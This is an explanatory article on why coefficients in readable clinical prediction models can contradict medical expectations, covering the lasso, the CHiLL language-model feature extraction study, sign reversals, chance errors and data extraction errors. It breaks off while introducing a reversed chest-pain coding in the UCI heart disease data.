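# Implausible coefficients in interpretable clinical models: extraction errors, spurious correlations and mistaken expert expectations

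## Clinical models that a doctor can read

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns facts about a patient into the probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital or a second admission within 30 days. Some models have millions of parameters, too many for anyone to read. Others are short, with a weight for each of a few features (inputs with a meaning that a clinician can state, such as "has chronic kidney disease"). These simple models remain the most popular in clinical practice, according to *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026). A clinician can work out a patient's score at the bedside with mental arithmetic, and an expert can audit the whole model and change it where necessary.

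An audit sometimes turns up a weight that contradicts medical knowledge, such as one that lowers the predicted risk for a condition that every doctor regards as dangerous. The computer may have recorded the condition wrongly. The data may contain a pattern that will not hold at another hospital. Or the doctor's expectation may be wrong, at least about the quantity that the weight estimates. These explanations call for different responses, and a doctor cannot tell from the weight alone which is correct.

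### From a coefficient to an odds ratio

Many short clinical models are logistic regressions. Such a model multiplies each feature x by a coefficient b, adds up the results, and treats the sum as the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of the outcome and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. The formula uses the logarithm of the odds because it can take any value, like the sum on the right, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Changing a yes-or-no feature from 0 (no) to 1 (yes) adds its coefficient b to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b, the odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means higher risk, one below 1 means lower risk, and a coefficient of 0 gives an odds ratio of 1.

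Feng and colleagues built a five-feature model to identify traumatic brain injury in children who come to an emergency department with a suspected head injury. These are its final coefficients, with the odds ratios worked out:

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of consciousness | 1.58 | 4.85 |
| Altered mental status | 0.73 | 2.08 |
| Headache | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Head trauma | 0.08 | 1.08 |
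| Normal gait | −0.22 | 0.80 |

Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of risks. If a child's risk without loss of consciousness would be 2%, the odds are 0.0204. Multiplying these by 4.85, the odds ratio for loss of consciousness, gives odds of 0.099. That is a risk of 9%, about four and a half times the starting risk. For a child who starts at 50%, the same odds ratio raises the risk to 83%, which is less than double.

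A coefficient also depends on the other features in the model. It describes what happens when one feature changes while the others stay the same, so adding or dropping one of them can change it a good deal. In *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, a tutorial for doctors, Sidebotham and Jones (2026) simulated 400 patients who needed a machine to support the heart and lungs after cardiac surgery. Of the patients with chronic kidney disease, 76% died, against 61% of the rest, for an odds ratio of 2.03. But the simulation made kidney disease more common in older patients, who were more likely to die regardless of kidney disease. Adding age, sex and type of surgery to the model reduced the odds ratio for kidney disease to 1.42. Both odds ratios are correct, but the first compares all patients who have kidney disease with all those who don't, while the second compares patients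 of the same age and sex who had the same type of surgery.

The 95% confidence interval around the odds ratio of 1.42 runs from 0.88 to 2.30, so these data are compatible with both a slightly protective effect and a doubling of the odds. With 400 patients, a coefficient can have an unexpected sign by chance alone.

The size of an odds ratio also depends on the variable's units. In the same model, the odds ratio for age is 1.04 per year, which looks negligible next to 1.42 but compounds to 1.48 over ten years.

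### How a penalty makes a model sparse

Ordinary fitting picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable, and it gives practically every candidate feature some weight, however useless the feature. With 30 or 300 candidates the result is no longer something a doctor can inspect. A sparse model is one that uses few features, and the standard automatic way to get one is the lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced for linear regression. Okyere and Nyanney (2026), in *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, write out the logistic version, which amounts to choosing the coefficients that maximise

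ℓ(b) − λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the coefficients fit the observed outcomes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every unit of coefficient costs λ, so a feature has to improve the fit by more than that to earn any weight at all.

Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the coefficients. Moving a coefficient from 0.01 to 0 barely reduces a squared penalty, so the coefficient tends to stay at some small value and the feature remains in the model. The lasso penalty falls by the same amount for each unit a coefficient shrinks, however close the coefficient is to zero, so the lasso can remove features entirely.

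The simplest case is linear regression with uncorrelated features on a common scale. Tibshirani showed that ridge then multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, while the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If the unpenalised coefficients are 1.2, 0.5 and −0.2, a ridge factor of 0.75 turns them into 0.9, 0.375 and −0.15, so all three features stay in the model. A lasso shift of 0.3 turns them into 0.9, 0.2 and 0, which removes the third feature. Tibshirani also used the lasso to predict prostate-specific antigen from eight clinical measures in men about to have prostate surgery. It kept three of them: cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles.

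The penalty requires features on a common scale. A coefficient per gram is a thousandth of the same coefficient per kilogram, so without rescaling, the choice of units would affect which features the penalty removes.

The lasso's choice of features can be unstable when features overlap, which matters to anyone judging a model by its coefficients. Okyere and Nyanney fitted penalised models to a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, many of them near-duplicates (radius, perimeter, area), and repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the training data. Only nine features met their stability threshold of being selected in 70% of the resamples. Ridge kept all 30, yet both models had an AUC of 0.999 on held-out patients. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) So a feature's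 absence from a sparse model is weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant, since a near-duplicate may have taken its place.

Tibshirani pointed out that with three or more features and at least moderate correlation among them, the lasso can also give a coefficient the opposite sign from the one ordinary least squares would give it. A minus sign that puzzles a doctor may therefore be a by-product of the lasso's penalty.

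Two other kinds of readable model relax logistic regression's assumption that each feature has a straight-line effect. The first, the additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, replaces each product bx with a curve f(x), so the reader gets one risk curve per feature, such as risk against age or risk against blood pressure. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a modern version that learns the curves one feature at a time in rotation. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses such models for patient risk because they split exactly into single-variable curves, which an analyst can edit. The second kind is a list of weighted if-then rules, such as "if the patient is over 70 and has low blood pressure, add 0.6". The best-known procedure for building one is RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu proposed in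 *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). As *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (2023) explains, RuleFit collects candidate rules from the branches of many decision trees, then uses a lasso penalty to weight them and discard most. The implausible item may be one stretch of a curve in an additive model or a single rule in a rule list.

### CHiLL: a radiologist's questions, a language model's answers

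Someone has to fill in the features for all these models, and much of what a doctor would want to use is in free text. *CHiLL* ("Crafting High-Level Latents"; McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to do this. An expert writes a question in plain English, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" The language model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers it from the note without any training examples for the task. Its answers become the features of an ordinary logistic regression.

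The answers need not be a flat yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and CHiLL computes the feature value as

P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

so that probabilities of 0.30 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no" give a value of 0.75. Because the notes are long, the system cuts each one into at most four chunks and keeps the highest value that any chunk produces. One passage that draws a confident but mistaken "yes" therefore sets the value for the whole note.

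McInerney and colleagues tried this on four tasks with public hospital data. Three were standard predictions: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, and which of a set of conditions a patient had (phenotyping). Their features were the ten most common diagnosis codes in the training data, reworded as questions, plus two custom questions about whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. Because the hospital had recorded the codes, the researchers could fit the same kind of model to extracted features and to reference features, then compare the two models.

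The fourth task was to sort chest X-ray reports under 12 labels, such as edema, pneumonia and fracture. Here a radiologist among the authors wrote the questions, 105 features in all, such as "clear lungs" and "bat wing opacity". The models were given only the text of the reports. The labels came from CheXpert, a program that labels reports automatically from the same text, so the models were predicting another program's output.

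| AUC | Phenotyping | Readmission | Mortality | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted features, yes or no | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Extracted features, probabilities | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Reference codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| Word statistics, 30,000 terms | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| Fine-tuned BERT (a neural network) | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

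Using the language model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers improved results on every task, by 0.02 to 0.09. This makes sense because a yes-or-no answer treats a hesitant "yes" at 0.55 the same as a confident one at 0.99. But probabilities make the coefficient harder to interpret, because it now describes a change from a certain "no" to a certain "yes" by the language model, which differs slightly from a comparison of patients with and without the condition.

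The readable models consistently performed worse than the unreadable ones. On the X-ray task, the gap probably overstates how much performance is lost by making a model readable, since CheXpert looks for wording in the report that the word-based models could also pick up. When the researchers limited the word-based models to 100 terms, CHiLL's probabilities did better on all four tasks, though only narrowly on X-rays (0.889 against 0.881).

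Extraction has since improved. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports 95.3% accuracy for a newer language model that answered questions about patient records. *ClinStructor* (2025) applies much the same idea with a fixed list of 50 questions and loses 2–3% in AUC.

### How far the coefficients matched the radiologist's judgement

The radiologist also marked which of the 105 features ought to support each of the 12 labels. These marks recorded an expert's expectations about the coefficients, separately from the fitting. McInerney and colleagues then ranked the features by coefficient and computed an AUC over features rather than patients. This AUC is the chance that a feature the radiologist marked as relevant has a higher coefficient than an unmarked one.

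The average AUC was 0.67, and ten of the 12 labels scored above 0.5. The paper's abstract describes the weights as aligning well with clinical expectations, which is generous. An AUC of 0.67 means about one pair in three is in the wrong order, and for seven of the 12 labels the highest coefficient belonged to a feature the radiologist had not marked.

Lung Opacity had the worst score, 0.29, but this overstates the problem. The published list puts only two questions under that label, one about blood and one about fluid in the air sacs of the lung. Questions that mention an opacity, such as "hazy opacity" and "lobar opacity", appear under pneumonia and other labels, so a model that reasonably gave them a high weight for Lung Opacity would still score badly. The markings were also not exhaustive, according to the paper. The score for Support Devices, 0.49, may be more worrying, because more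 than twenty questions are under that label, from pacemakers to chest tubes, and the coefficients ranked them no better than chance.

### Three cases

McInerney and colleagues looked at some coefficients and predictions individually, and here the paper is at its most useful.

In the readmission model, coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) came out as one of the strongest features, which made no sense to the authors. It was not a top feature in the model that they fitted to the reference codes. The patients and outcomes were the same, so the feature values must account for the difference, and the authors suspect imperfect extraction. The comparison is a good one, with two reservations. Diagnosis codes contain errors of their own. And the swap replaced all the features at once, so the coefficient for atherosclerosis may have moved because its neighbours changed. (In the same model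 the question about life-threatening conditions ended up at the bottom of the ranking. The authors call that intuitive. Another reader might well have flagged it.)

The second case comes from the model for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The feature "apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung on the X-ray, points to a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax can make the lung collapse, so the feature should count in favour of atelectasis, but in the model it counts against. The authors speculate that a pneumothorax is so urgent that a radiologist who finds one may not look for, or mention, the atelectasis that comes with it. If so, the coefficient correctly reflects what radiologists report but not how the two conditions are related in patients. This explanation is plausible, but the paper contains no test of it.

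In the third case, a single prediction looked suspicious. The model assigned edema (fluid in the lungs) to a report that CheXpert, whose labels the researchers used to score the model, had labelled as negative. The radiologist reviewed the features behind this apparent false positive. The top ones, "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid", described the report accurately, though they more often indicate pneumonia or something else. After reading the report itself, the radiologist concluded that it did call for the edema label, so the model was correct and CheXpert's label was wrong.

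In a contrasting example from an appendix, the model correctly predicted pneumonia for one report even though consolidation had a negative coefficient. Consolidation, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, is a classic sign of pneumonia. The language model detected it in that report, but extraction may have failed in enough of the training reports to distort the coefficient. The paper does not explain why the coefficient is negative.

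### The question that CHiLL left open

In discussing their paper's limitations, McInerney and colleagues ask, "Can we manually intervene when a model learns a counter-intuitive dependency?" Such a dependency is a learned coefficient that contradicts an expert's expectation. They name three possible causes: the language model extracted the feature incorrectly, the data contain a spurious correlation that does not hold in general, or the expert was wrong. They call the last less likely.

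That ranking isn't based on a count. The paper offers one suspected extraction error, one conjecture about reporting habits, and one unexplained minus sign, and the authors confirmed none of them. Their list also has no category for the edema case, where the outcome label was wrong. Wrong labels can distort a coefficient as well as a score if there are enough of them and they correlate with a feature.

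They suggest pruning, or removing the offending predictor from the model, but leave it to future work to test whether this improves performance on patients the model has not seen. In one experiment they deleted features from a trained model to see how widely the useful information was spread among the 105, but they deleted them either at random or starting with the smallest coefficients, never because a doctor doubted them.

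## When a coefficient contradicts an expectation

The three explanations McInerney and colleagues offered all depend on someone being able to tell when a coefficient contradicts an expert's belief. This is harder than it sounds, because doctors mostly have beliefs about patients, not coefficients, and it takes some work to translate a belief about patients into one about a coefficient.

### Sign, size and relevance

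An expectation can be written down as the range of values that a clinician would accept for a coefficient. The clinician sets this range before seeing the fitted model, because a doctor who has already seen a coefficient can usually think of an explanation for it. A coefficient is counter-intuitive if its fitted value falls outside the range. This definition does not specify a cause, since either the coefficient or the expectation could be wrong.

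An expectation about sign rules out coefficients on one side of zero. For example, chronic kidney disease should not lower the risk of death. An expectation about size sets a narrower range. A doctor might accept an odds ratio for kidney disease anywhere between 1.2 and 3 but be surprised by 15, even though the direction is right. An expectation about relevance is about whether the feature should matter at all, so the acceptable range is either a narrow band around zero or everything outside that band. In CHiLL, the negative coefficient for apical lucency contradicted an expectation about sign, and the large coefficient for coronary atherosclerosis contradicted one about relevance.

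In a sparse model, a feature that experts expect to matter often has a coefficient of zero merely because the lasso kept a near-duplicate of it. A sign opposite to the one expected deserves more attention, but the coefficient is still only an estimate. If a doctor expects an odds ratio of at least 1.2 and the model gives 0.9 with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.35, the estimate is below the expected range, but the data are compatible with the doctor's belief.

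### Three things a doctor might mean

Suppose a doctor expects kidney disease to "raise the risk" of death after heart surgery. That could be a belief about any of these quantities:

- **The raw association.** Patients with kidney disease die more often than patients without it.
- **The adjusted association.** Patients with kidney disease die more often than patients without it who have the same values on every other feature in the model.
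- **The causal effect.** If doctors could prevent or cure the kidney disease, fewer of these patients would die.

A coefficient estimates the adjusted association, not either of the other two. In Sidebotham and Jones's simulated patients, adjustment shrank the odds ratio for kidney disease but left it above 1, so a doctor who confused the adjusted and unadjusted associations would still have had the direction right. In other cases, adjustment can reverse the direction.

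Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example where a feature's coefficient differs from both its raw association with the outcome and its causal effect. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simplified equation, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is unrelated to how much they ate that morning. The raw association between carbohydrate and diabetes is therefore zero, and so is the causal effect of a single breakfast on diabetes.

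Yet the equation implies that a logistic regression on both features, given enough data, will give coefficients of 0.4 per unit of glucose and −0.16 per gram of carbohydrate. For a given glucose reading, ten more grams of carbohydrate at breakfast divide the odds of diabetes by about five. The coefficient is −(0.4 × 0.4) because each gram of carbohydrate accounts for 0.4 units of glucose, and each unit of glucose adds 0.4 to the log odds. A patient with a reading of 130 has a 21% chance of diabetes after a 60-gram breakfast but a 99% chance after a 20-gram one, because the smaller breakfast can't explain the reading. The negative coefficient corrects the glucose test for breakfast, and it would be absurd only if it were read as the effect of breakfast on diabetes.

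A coefficient may have a causal meaning other than the one a doctor expects. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named after the table where medical papers usually print such coefficients, Westreich and Greenland (2013) consider a logistic model of stroke with HIV infection, smoking and age as features. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect stroke. The HIV coefficient then captures the whole effect of HIV on the log odds of stroke. The smoking coefficient captures only the part of smoking's effect that does not run through HIV, and the age coefficient captures only the part of age's effect that does not run through smoking or HIV.

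Now suppose that an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient still estimates the same causal effect, but the smoking and age coefficients no longer estimate causal effects. The age coefficient is affected even though age and the unmeasured factor are unrelated in the population, because they become related among people who smoke the same amount, much as breakfast and diabetes do among people with the same glucose.

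*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model applies the same adjustments to every variable in it, although an adjustment that is right for one variable may be wrong for another. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (Carlin and Moreno-Betancur, 2023) concludes that no reasonable assumptions would let every coefficient in a model estimate its variable's causal effect at once.

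Doctors learn mostly raw associations from experience on the wards, and causal effects from physiology and clinical trials. Hardly any have direct experience of the adjusted association that a coefficient represents, because it depends on the other features in the model, which change from one model to the next.

### How a positive association gets a negative coefficient

The simplest case needs two features, A and B, and a linear regression. Rescale everything to have a standard deviation of 1. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give the standard formula for A's coefficient in terms of three correlations:

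coefficient of A = (r_A − r_AB × r_B) / (1 − r_AB²)

Here r_A and r_B are the correlations of A and B with the outcome, and r_AB is their correlation with each other. Swapping A and B gives the other coefficient. Suppose A correlates 0.3 with the outcome, B correlates 0.5, and they correlate 0.8 with each other. Then

coefficient of A = (0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.64) = −0.28

coefficient of B = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.72

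A predictor can have a negative coefficient even when patients with more of it have more of the outcome. Suppose predictors A and B have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 with the outcome. The overlap with B would by itself give A a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the outcome. The actual correlation is only 0.3, so at any given level of B, a higher A must go with less of the outcome. In a linear regression on both predictors, the standardized coefficients are therefore −0.28 for A and 0.72 for B. These coefficients are consistent with the positive correlation between A and the outcome, because patients who are one standard deviation higher on A are on average 0.8 standard deviations higher on B, and −0.28 + 0.8 × 0.72 ≈ 0.3.

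When the correlations are positive, A's sign reverses whenever r_AB is greater than r_A / r_B, as in the example, where 0.8 is greater than 0.6. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, only the feature less correlated with the outcome can reverse sign, and only if it is more correlated with the other feature than with the outcome.

Nickerson and Brown work through several cases in which r_AB is 0.60 and the stronger feature correlates 0.44 with the outcome. Among them are all the kinds of surprise that a doctor might have about the weaker feature:

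| Raw correlation with outcome | Coefficient | Expectation it could upset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.10 | Size |
| 0.10 | −0.26 | Sign |
| 0.00 | −0.41 | Relevance |
| −0.20 | −0.73 | Size |

In real data too, a feature that correlates positively with an outcome can get a negative coefficient. In *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, Hu and Yang (2026) report correlations from a well-known body fat dataset. Body fat correlates 0.62 with weight and 0.82 with abdominal circumference. But weight and abdominal circumference correlate 0.87, which is more than 0.62 / 0.82 = 0.76, so a regression on those two features gives weight a coefficient of about −0.38. Among people with the same abdominal circumference, heavier people tend to have less body fat, presumably because more of their weight is muscle and bone. The circumferences of the neck, chest, hip, thigh,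 knee, ankle, biceps, forearm and wrist would also each get a negative coefficient if paired with that of the abdomen, although all of them tend to be larger in people with more body fat.

*Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) gives a medical example, using a simulated survey of 1,000 men. High blood pressure was less common in men with a low birth weight than in the others (27.2% against 36.2%). Yet when the men were split by current weight, it was slightly more common in those with a low birth weight in both groups (23.1% against 19.9% among men weighing 90 kg or less, and 56.9% against 55.0% among heavier men). Small babies tend to become lighter adults, and lighter adults have lower blood pressure.

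Whether the raw or the adjusted comparison answers the question depends on how the variables are related. If a high birth weight raises blood pressure partly by making people bigger, adjusting for current weight removes part of the effect. If some other factor determines both weights, the adjustment may be appropriate. Tu and colleagues point out that both accounts fit the same correlations equally well. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, therefore treats the choice between the raw and the adjusted figure as a causal question that statistical criteria cannot settle. Building a prediction model doesn't require answering that question. The model includes both weights if they improve its predictions, and its coefficient for birth weight is then the adjusted one, even if the doctor was thinking of the raw association.

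#### Logistic models and longer lists of features

The two-feature formula applies to linear regression, but logistic regression behaves similarly. Owen and Roediger (2014), in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, proved that in a model with a single feature, the coefficient always has the same sign as the feature's average among patients with the outcome minus its average among the rest. This holds even when the feature has outliers or a skewed distribution.

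With several features, individual signs can reverse. Suppose A and B follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8 in both groups of patients, and the patients with the outcome average 0.3 standard deviations higher on A and 0.5 higher on B. The same algebra again gives coefficients of −0.28 for A and 0.72 for B, or odds ratios of 0.76 and 2.06 per standard deviation. Owen and Roediger showed that if each coefficient is multiplied by its feature's difference in averages, the products add up to a positive number unless the groups have identical averages. At least one coefficient must therefore have the same sign as its raw association.

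Longer lists of variables make sign reversals harder to foresee. Hu and Yang prove that for any linear regression and any selection of its coefficients, there are additional variables that would reverse the signs of only those coefficients. A large enough pool of candidates is likely to contain such a variable, and the reversed coefficients can be statistically significant. Hu and Yang worry mainly about researchers who deliberately search for one, but they also give an unintentional example from economics, where an analysis of 67 possible causes of growth used nearly 89 million regressions. Half of the top 18 variables changed sign in more than 2% of the regressions.

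*High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) gives an example from horse racing. A horse's average finishing position in past races has a correlation of −0.12 with winning, which is the expected sign because a high number means a poor finish. Its coefficient was −0.32 in a model without a separate estimate of each horse's ability, but +0.65 in the full model, which includes that estimate. The two features share information about how good the horse is, and in the full model the ability estimate captured most of it.

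A researcher can sometimes rule out a reversal. Knaeble and Dutter (2015), in *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*, derive conditions for a reversal when one or more features are added to a model. If subject knowledge shows that no plausible additions could meet those conditions, the direction is secure even though nobody knows the right model.

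### Wrong signs by chance

All the reversals described so far would persist with unlimited data, but in a small sample a coefficient can also have the wrong sign by chance. In the full data from a study of metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in a newborn's blood, the odds ratio for gestational age was 1.17 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.27), which is in the direction obstetricians expect. The coefficient had the opposite sign in 37.3% of random samples of 50 patients from the same data, 25.4% of samples of 250, and 11.0% of samples of 1,000.

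These percentages depend on how many standard errors the true coefficient is from zero (the standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth). If estimates follow a normal distribution, a coefficient that is truly one standard error from zero has the wrong sign 16% of the time, and one that is two standard errors from zero has the wrong sign 2.3% of the time. The 11.0% error rate for gestational age means that its true coefficient was about 1.2 standard errors from zero in samples of 1,000. Larger samples help, but halving the standard error takes four times as many patients.

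The same reasoning applies to the simulated heart patients, where the adjusted odds ratio for kidney disease is about 1.4 standard errors from no effect. If that were the true odds ratio, kidney disease would look protective in roughly one of every 13 studies of that size.

Overlapping features make both systematic and chance reversals more likely. When two features have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of about 1 / √(1 − 0.64) = 1.67. This reduces the precision of those coefficients about as much as losing nearly two thirds of the patients would.

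#### After feature selection

The coefficients a doctor sees have usually passed some form of selection, which generally keeps only those that look large. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, studied how selecting for statistical significance affects estimates. They define the sign error rate as the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true size.

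Their main example is a published finding that attractive parents are 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter, with a standard error of 3.3 points. They judge from the literature on sex ratios that any real difference must be well under one point. Even if it were a full point, 19% of statistically significant results from a study of this size would have the wrong sign, and significant results would on average be eight times too large.

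Their definitions can be applied to a coefficient at various true distances from zero, assuming normally distributed estimates:

| True coefficient, in standard errors | Wrong sign, all estimates | Wrong sign, significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 20% | 7.9 |
| 0.65 | 26% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | under 0.01% | 1.4 |

Selecting features by significance lowers the share of wrong signs, because an estimate on the wrong side of zero must be further from the true value to reach significance. But a weak feature passes selection only when chance has inflated its coefficient, so the wrong signs that remain are on large coefficients. To a doctor, these look like strong effects in an impossible direction.

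The lasso also filters coefficients, and a looser filter lets through more with the wrong sign. If the penalty amounts to a cut-off at one standard error instead of the usual 1.96, the wrong-sign rate in the top row rises from 20% to 29%. Apart from any noise in the estimate, selection can also change what a coefficient means, because that depends on which other terms are in the model. Hu and Yang cite an earlier finding that removing 5% of the observations can make the lasso choose models that differ by more than 15 terms on average.

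Using sign error rates to judge a particular coefficient requires assuming a true effect size from outside the data. A doctor who is convinced that a coefficient is wrong can always assume a tiny true effect and get a high error rate. Gelman has since described the calculations as having rhetorical value. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised to learn that Gelman would not use them in practice, since the 2014 paper recommends them both before and after data collection. The calculations are still useful for showing that a small dataset with many weak candidates will produce some convincing but wrong coefficients, though they can't identify which ones are wrong.

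### Does an implausible coefficient show that a model is defective?

A doctor who rejects a model because of one coefficient is relying on an argument like this:

1. Medical knowledge tells us the direction of the relation between this feature and the outcome.
2. In a sound model, the feature's coefficient has that direction.
3. This coefficient has the opposite direction.
4. Therefore the model is not sound.

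The argument is valid, and its premises are sometimes true. Owen and Roediger mention experiments on explosives and toxic doses where, according to established science, a stronger stimulus can only make the response more likely. Such experiments occasionally yield a negative slope. The stimulus is the only feature, so there is nothing to adjust for, and the experimenter sets its level, so the association is also the causal effect. All three quantities are therefore the same, and the negative slope must be an accident of the sample. One recommended response is to continue testing.

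Predictors in a clinical model need not be causes of the outcome. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts blood clots in cancer patients. One of its two predictors is D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun. D-dimer predicts clots well but doesn't cause them. Because each coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the model, Arnold and colleagues advise against interpreting individual coefficients in most cases.

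The D-dimer example proves less than it may seem to, because any doctor would expect D-dimer to have a positive coefficient whether or not it is a cause, and would be right to worry about a negative one. A stronger objection to the claim that a sound model must match medical knowledge is that an association can change sign after adjustment for other variables. Heavier people tend to be fatter, but a regression that also includes abdomen size can correctly give weight a negative coefficient. Medical knowledge constrains a coefficient only if it is knowledge about the adjusted association.

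Defenders of the argument can also make a case that doesn't depend on causes. If a sign contradicts everything doctors have seen elsewhere, it may be peculiar to the hospital that supplied the data, and the model will then do worse at the next one. This is clearly right about signs that come from chance, and often right about those that reflect local treatment habits or an unusual mix of patients. For signs that come from overlapping features, whether it is right depends on what stays the same between hospitals. Suppose A and B have the same correlations with the outcome at the new hospital as at the old one, but their correlation with each other is only 0.5. The correct coefficient for A is then (0.3 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.07, so the −0.28 from the old hospital has the wrong sign.

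In the breakfast example, the model transfers because of its implausible coefficient. The −0.16 depends on how carbohydrate and diabetes affect glucose and on the amount of noise, not on how much people eat, so the model would work equally well at a clinic where every patient has fasted. A glucose-only model trained on the patients who had eaten would give a fasting patient with a reading of 125 a 7% chance of diabetes. The model with the implausible coefficient gives the same patient more than 99%, which is correct under the equation. Whether models with surprising signs transfer worse on average is an empirical question that a collection of examples can't settle.

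The rejoinder also appeals to trust. Doctors may refuse to use a model that makes a dangerous condition appear protective, and a model that nobody uses helps no patients. That is a good reason to explain the coefficient or look for an equally accurate model without it, but doctors' distrust does not make the predictions less accurate. Relying on surprise also leaves plausible coefficients unexamined, because few doctors would question one that has the expected sign, even if it is much too large. If a feature's true coefficient is one standard error from zero, an estimate that reaches significance will have the expected sign 99% of the time and be two and a half times too large on average.

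An implausible coefficient can be strong or weak evidence of a problem. If the coefficient has an unexpected sign and a narrow confidence interval, and its feature doesn't overlap with any other in the model, then probably either something is wrong with the data or the doctor's belief is false for these patients. The same sign is very weak evidence if the feature is one of ten overlapping body measurements.

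## Errors in extracting or recording a feature

If neither chance nor overlap between features explains a surprising coefficient, the column of data behind it may be wrong. An extraction error is a recorded value that differs from the patient's true value for the named feature. For example, the column "has chronic kidney disease" might contain a 1 for someone with healthy kidneys, or a 0 for someone on dialysis. Language models, simpler programs and people filling in forms all make such errors.

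### How a wrong value gets into the data

Clinical notes mention many conditions that the patient doesn't have, because doctors write down what they have ruled out. *ClinicalBench* (2026) reports that 15.7% of the medical concepts in a set of notes from MIMIC-IV, a public database of Boston hospital records, referred to something absent, uncertain, past or hypothetical. A program that treats every mention as a "yes" would get all of these wrong. Most programs look for negation, but they can miss it. The program in *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* missed a misspelt "denies" and recorded symptoms that the patient had denied. The language model in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* had trouble with entries such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative", where "negative" might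 apply to both symptoms or only to the second.

Programs also confuse the patient's history with the present illness. Reviewers for *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds timelines from mental health records, found 608 timing errors in the 52 notes they read, and 50 of those notes had at least one. In 151 cases, the system had dated a medication from before the admission to the admission itself. A feature such as "received a sedative in hospital" would then include patients who had taken one only at home.

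Extraction errors sometimes come from the question itself. CHiLL's question about whether the condition was life-threatening, for example, is hard to answer for a patient with five conditions. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes clinical researchers writing instructions for language models to extract features. The models mostly followed the instructions well, but the researchers struggled to decide which notes the models should read. For pathology reports, they wanted only the diagnostic section, not the clinical history, and telling the model to ignore the history worked imperfectly.

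Errors can also enter after extraction, when an analyst fills in missing values. Blood lactate, for example, rises in shock. If the analyst replaces each missing lactate result with a normal value, a patient who dies before anyone draws blood is recorded as a death with normal lactate. Automatic cleaning carries a similar risk, because a feasible value isn't necessarily the true one. In *Improving clinical decision support through interpretable machine learning and error handling*, Arora, Mortagy and colleagues (2025) moved physiologically impossible values into the feasible range before fitting a model to predict sepsis. The model reached an AUC of 0.91, 15% better than one without this processing. But the processing also added features that measure how far each patient is from healthy physiology, so the error handling may account for only part of the improvement.

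### A chest-pain code with its labels reversed

One instructive recent case involves an error in how chest pain is coded in the UCI Heart Disease data, which four medical centres collected in the 1980s and which are now a standard dataset for teaching and testing machine learning. The variable runs from 1 to 4. According to the documentation, 1 means typical angina (pain behind the breastbone that comes with exertion and goes away with rest) and 4 means no symptoms. Under this coding, 72.9% of the Cleveland patients without chest pain had coronary artery disease, compared with 30.4% of those with typical angina, which is the opposite of what cardiologists would expect.

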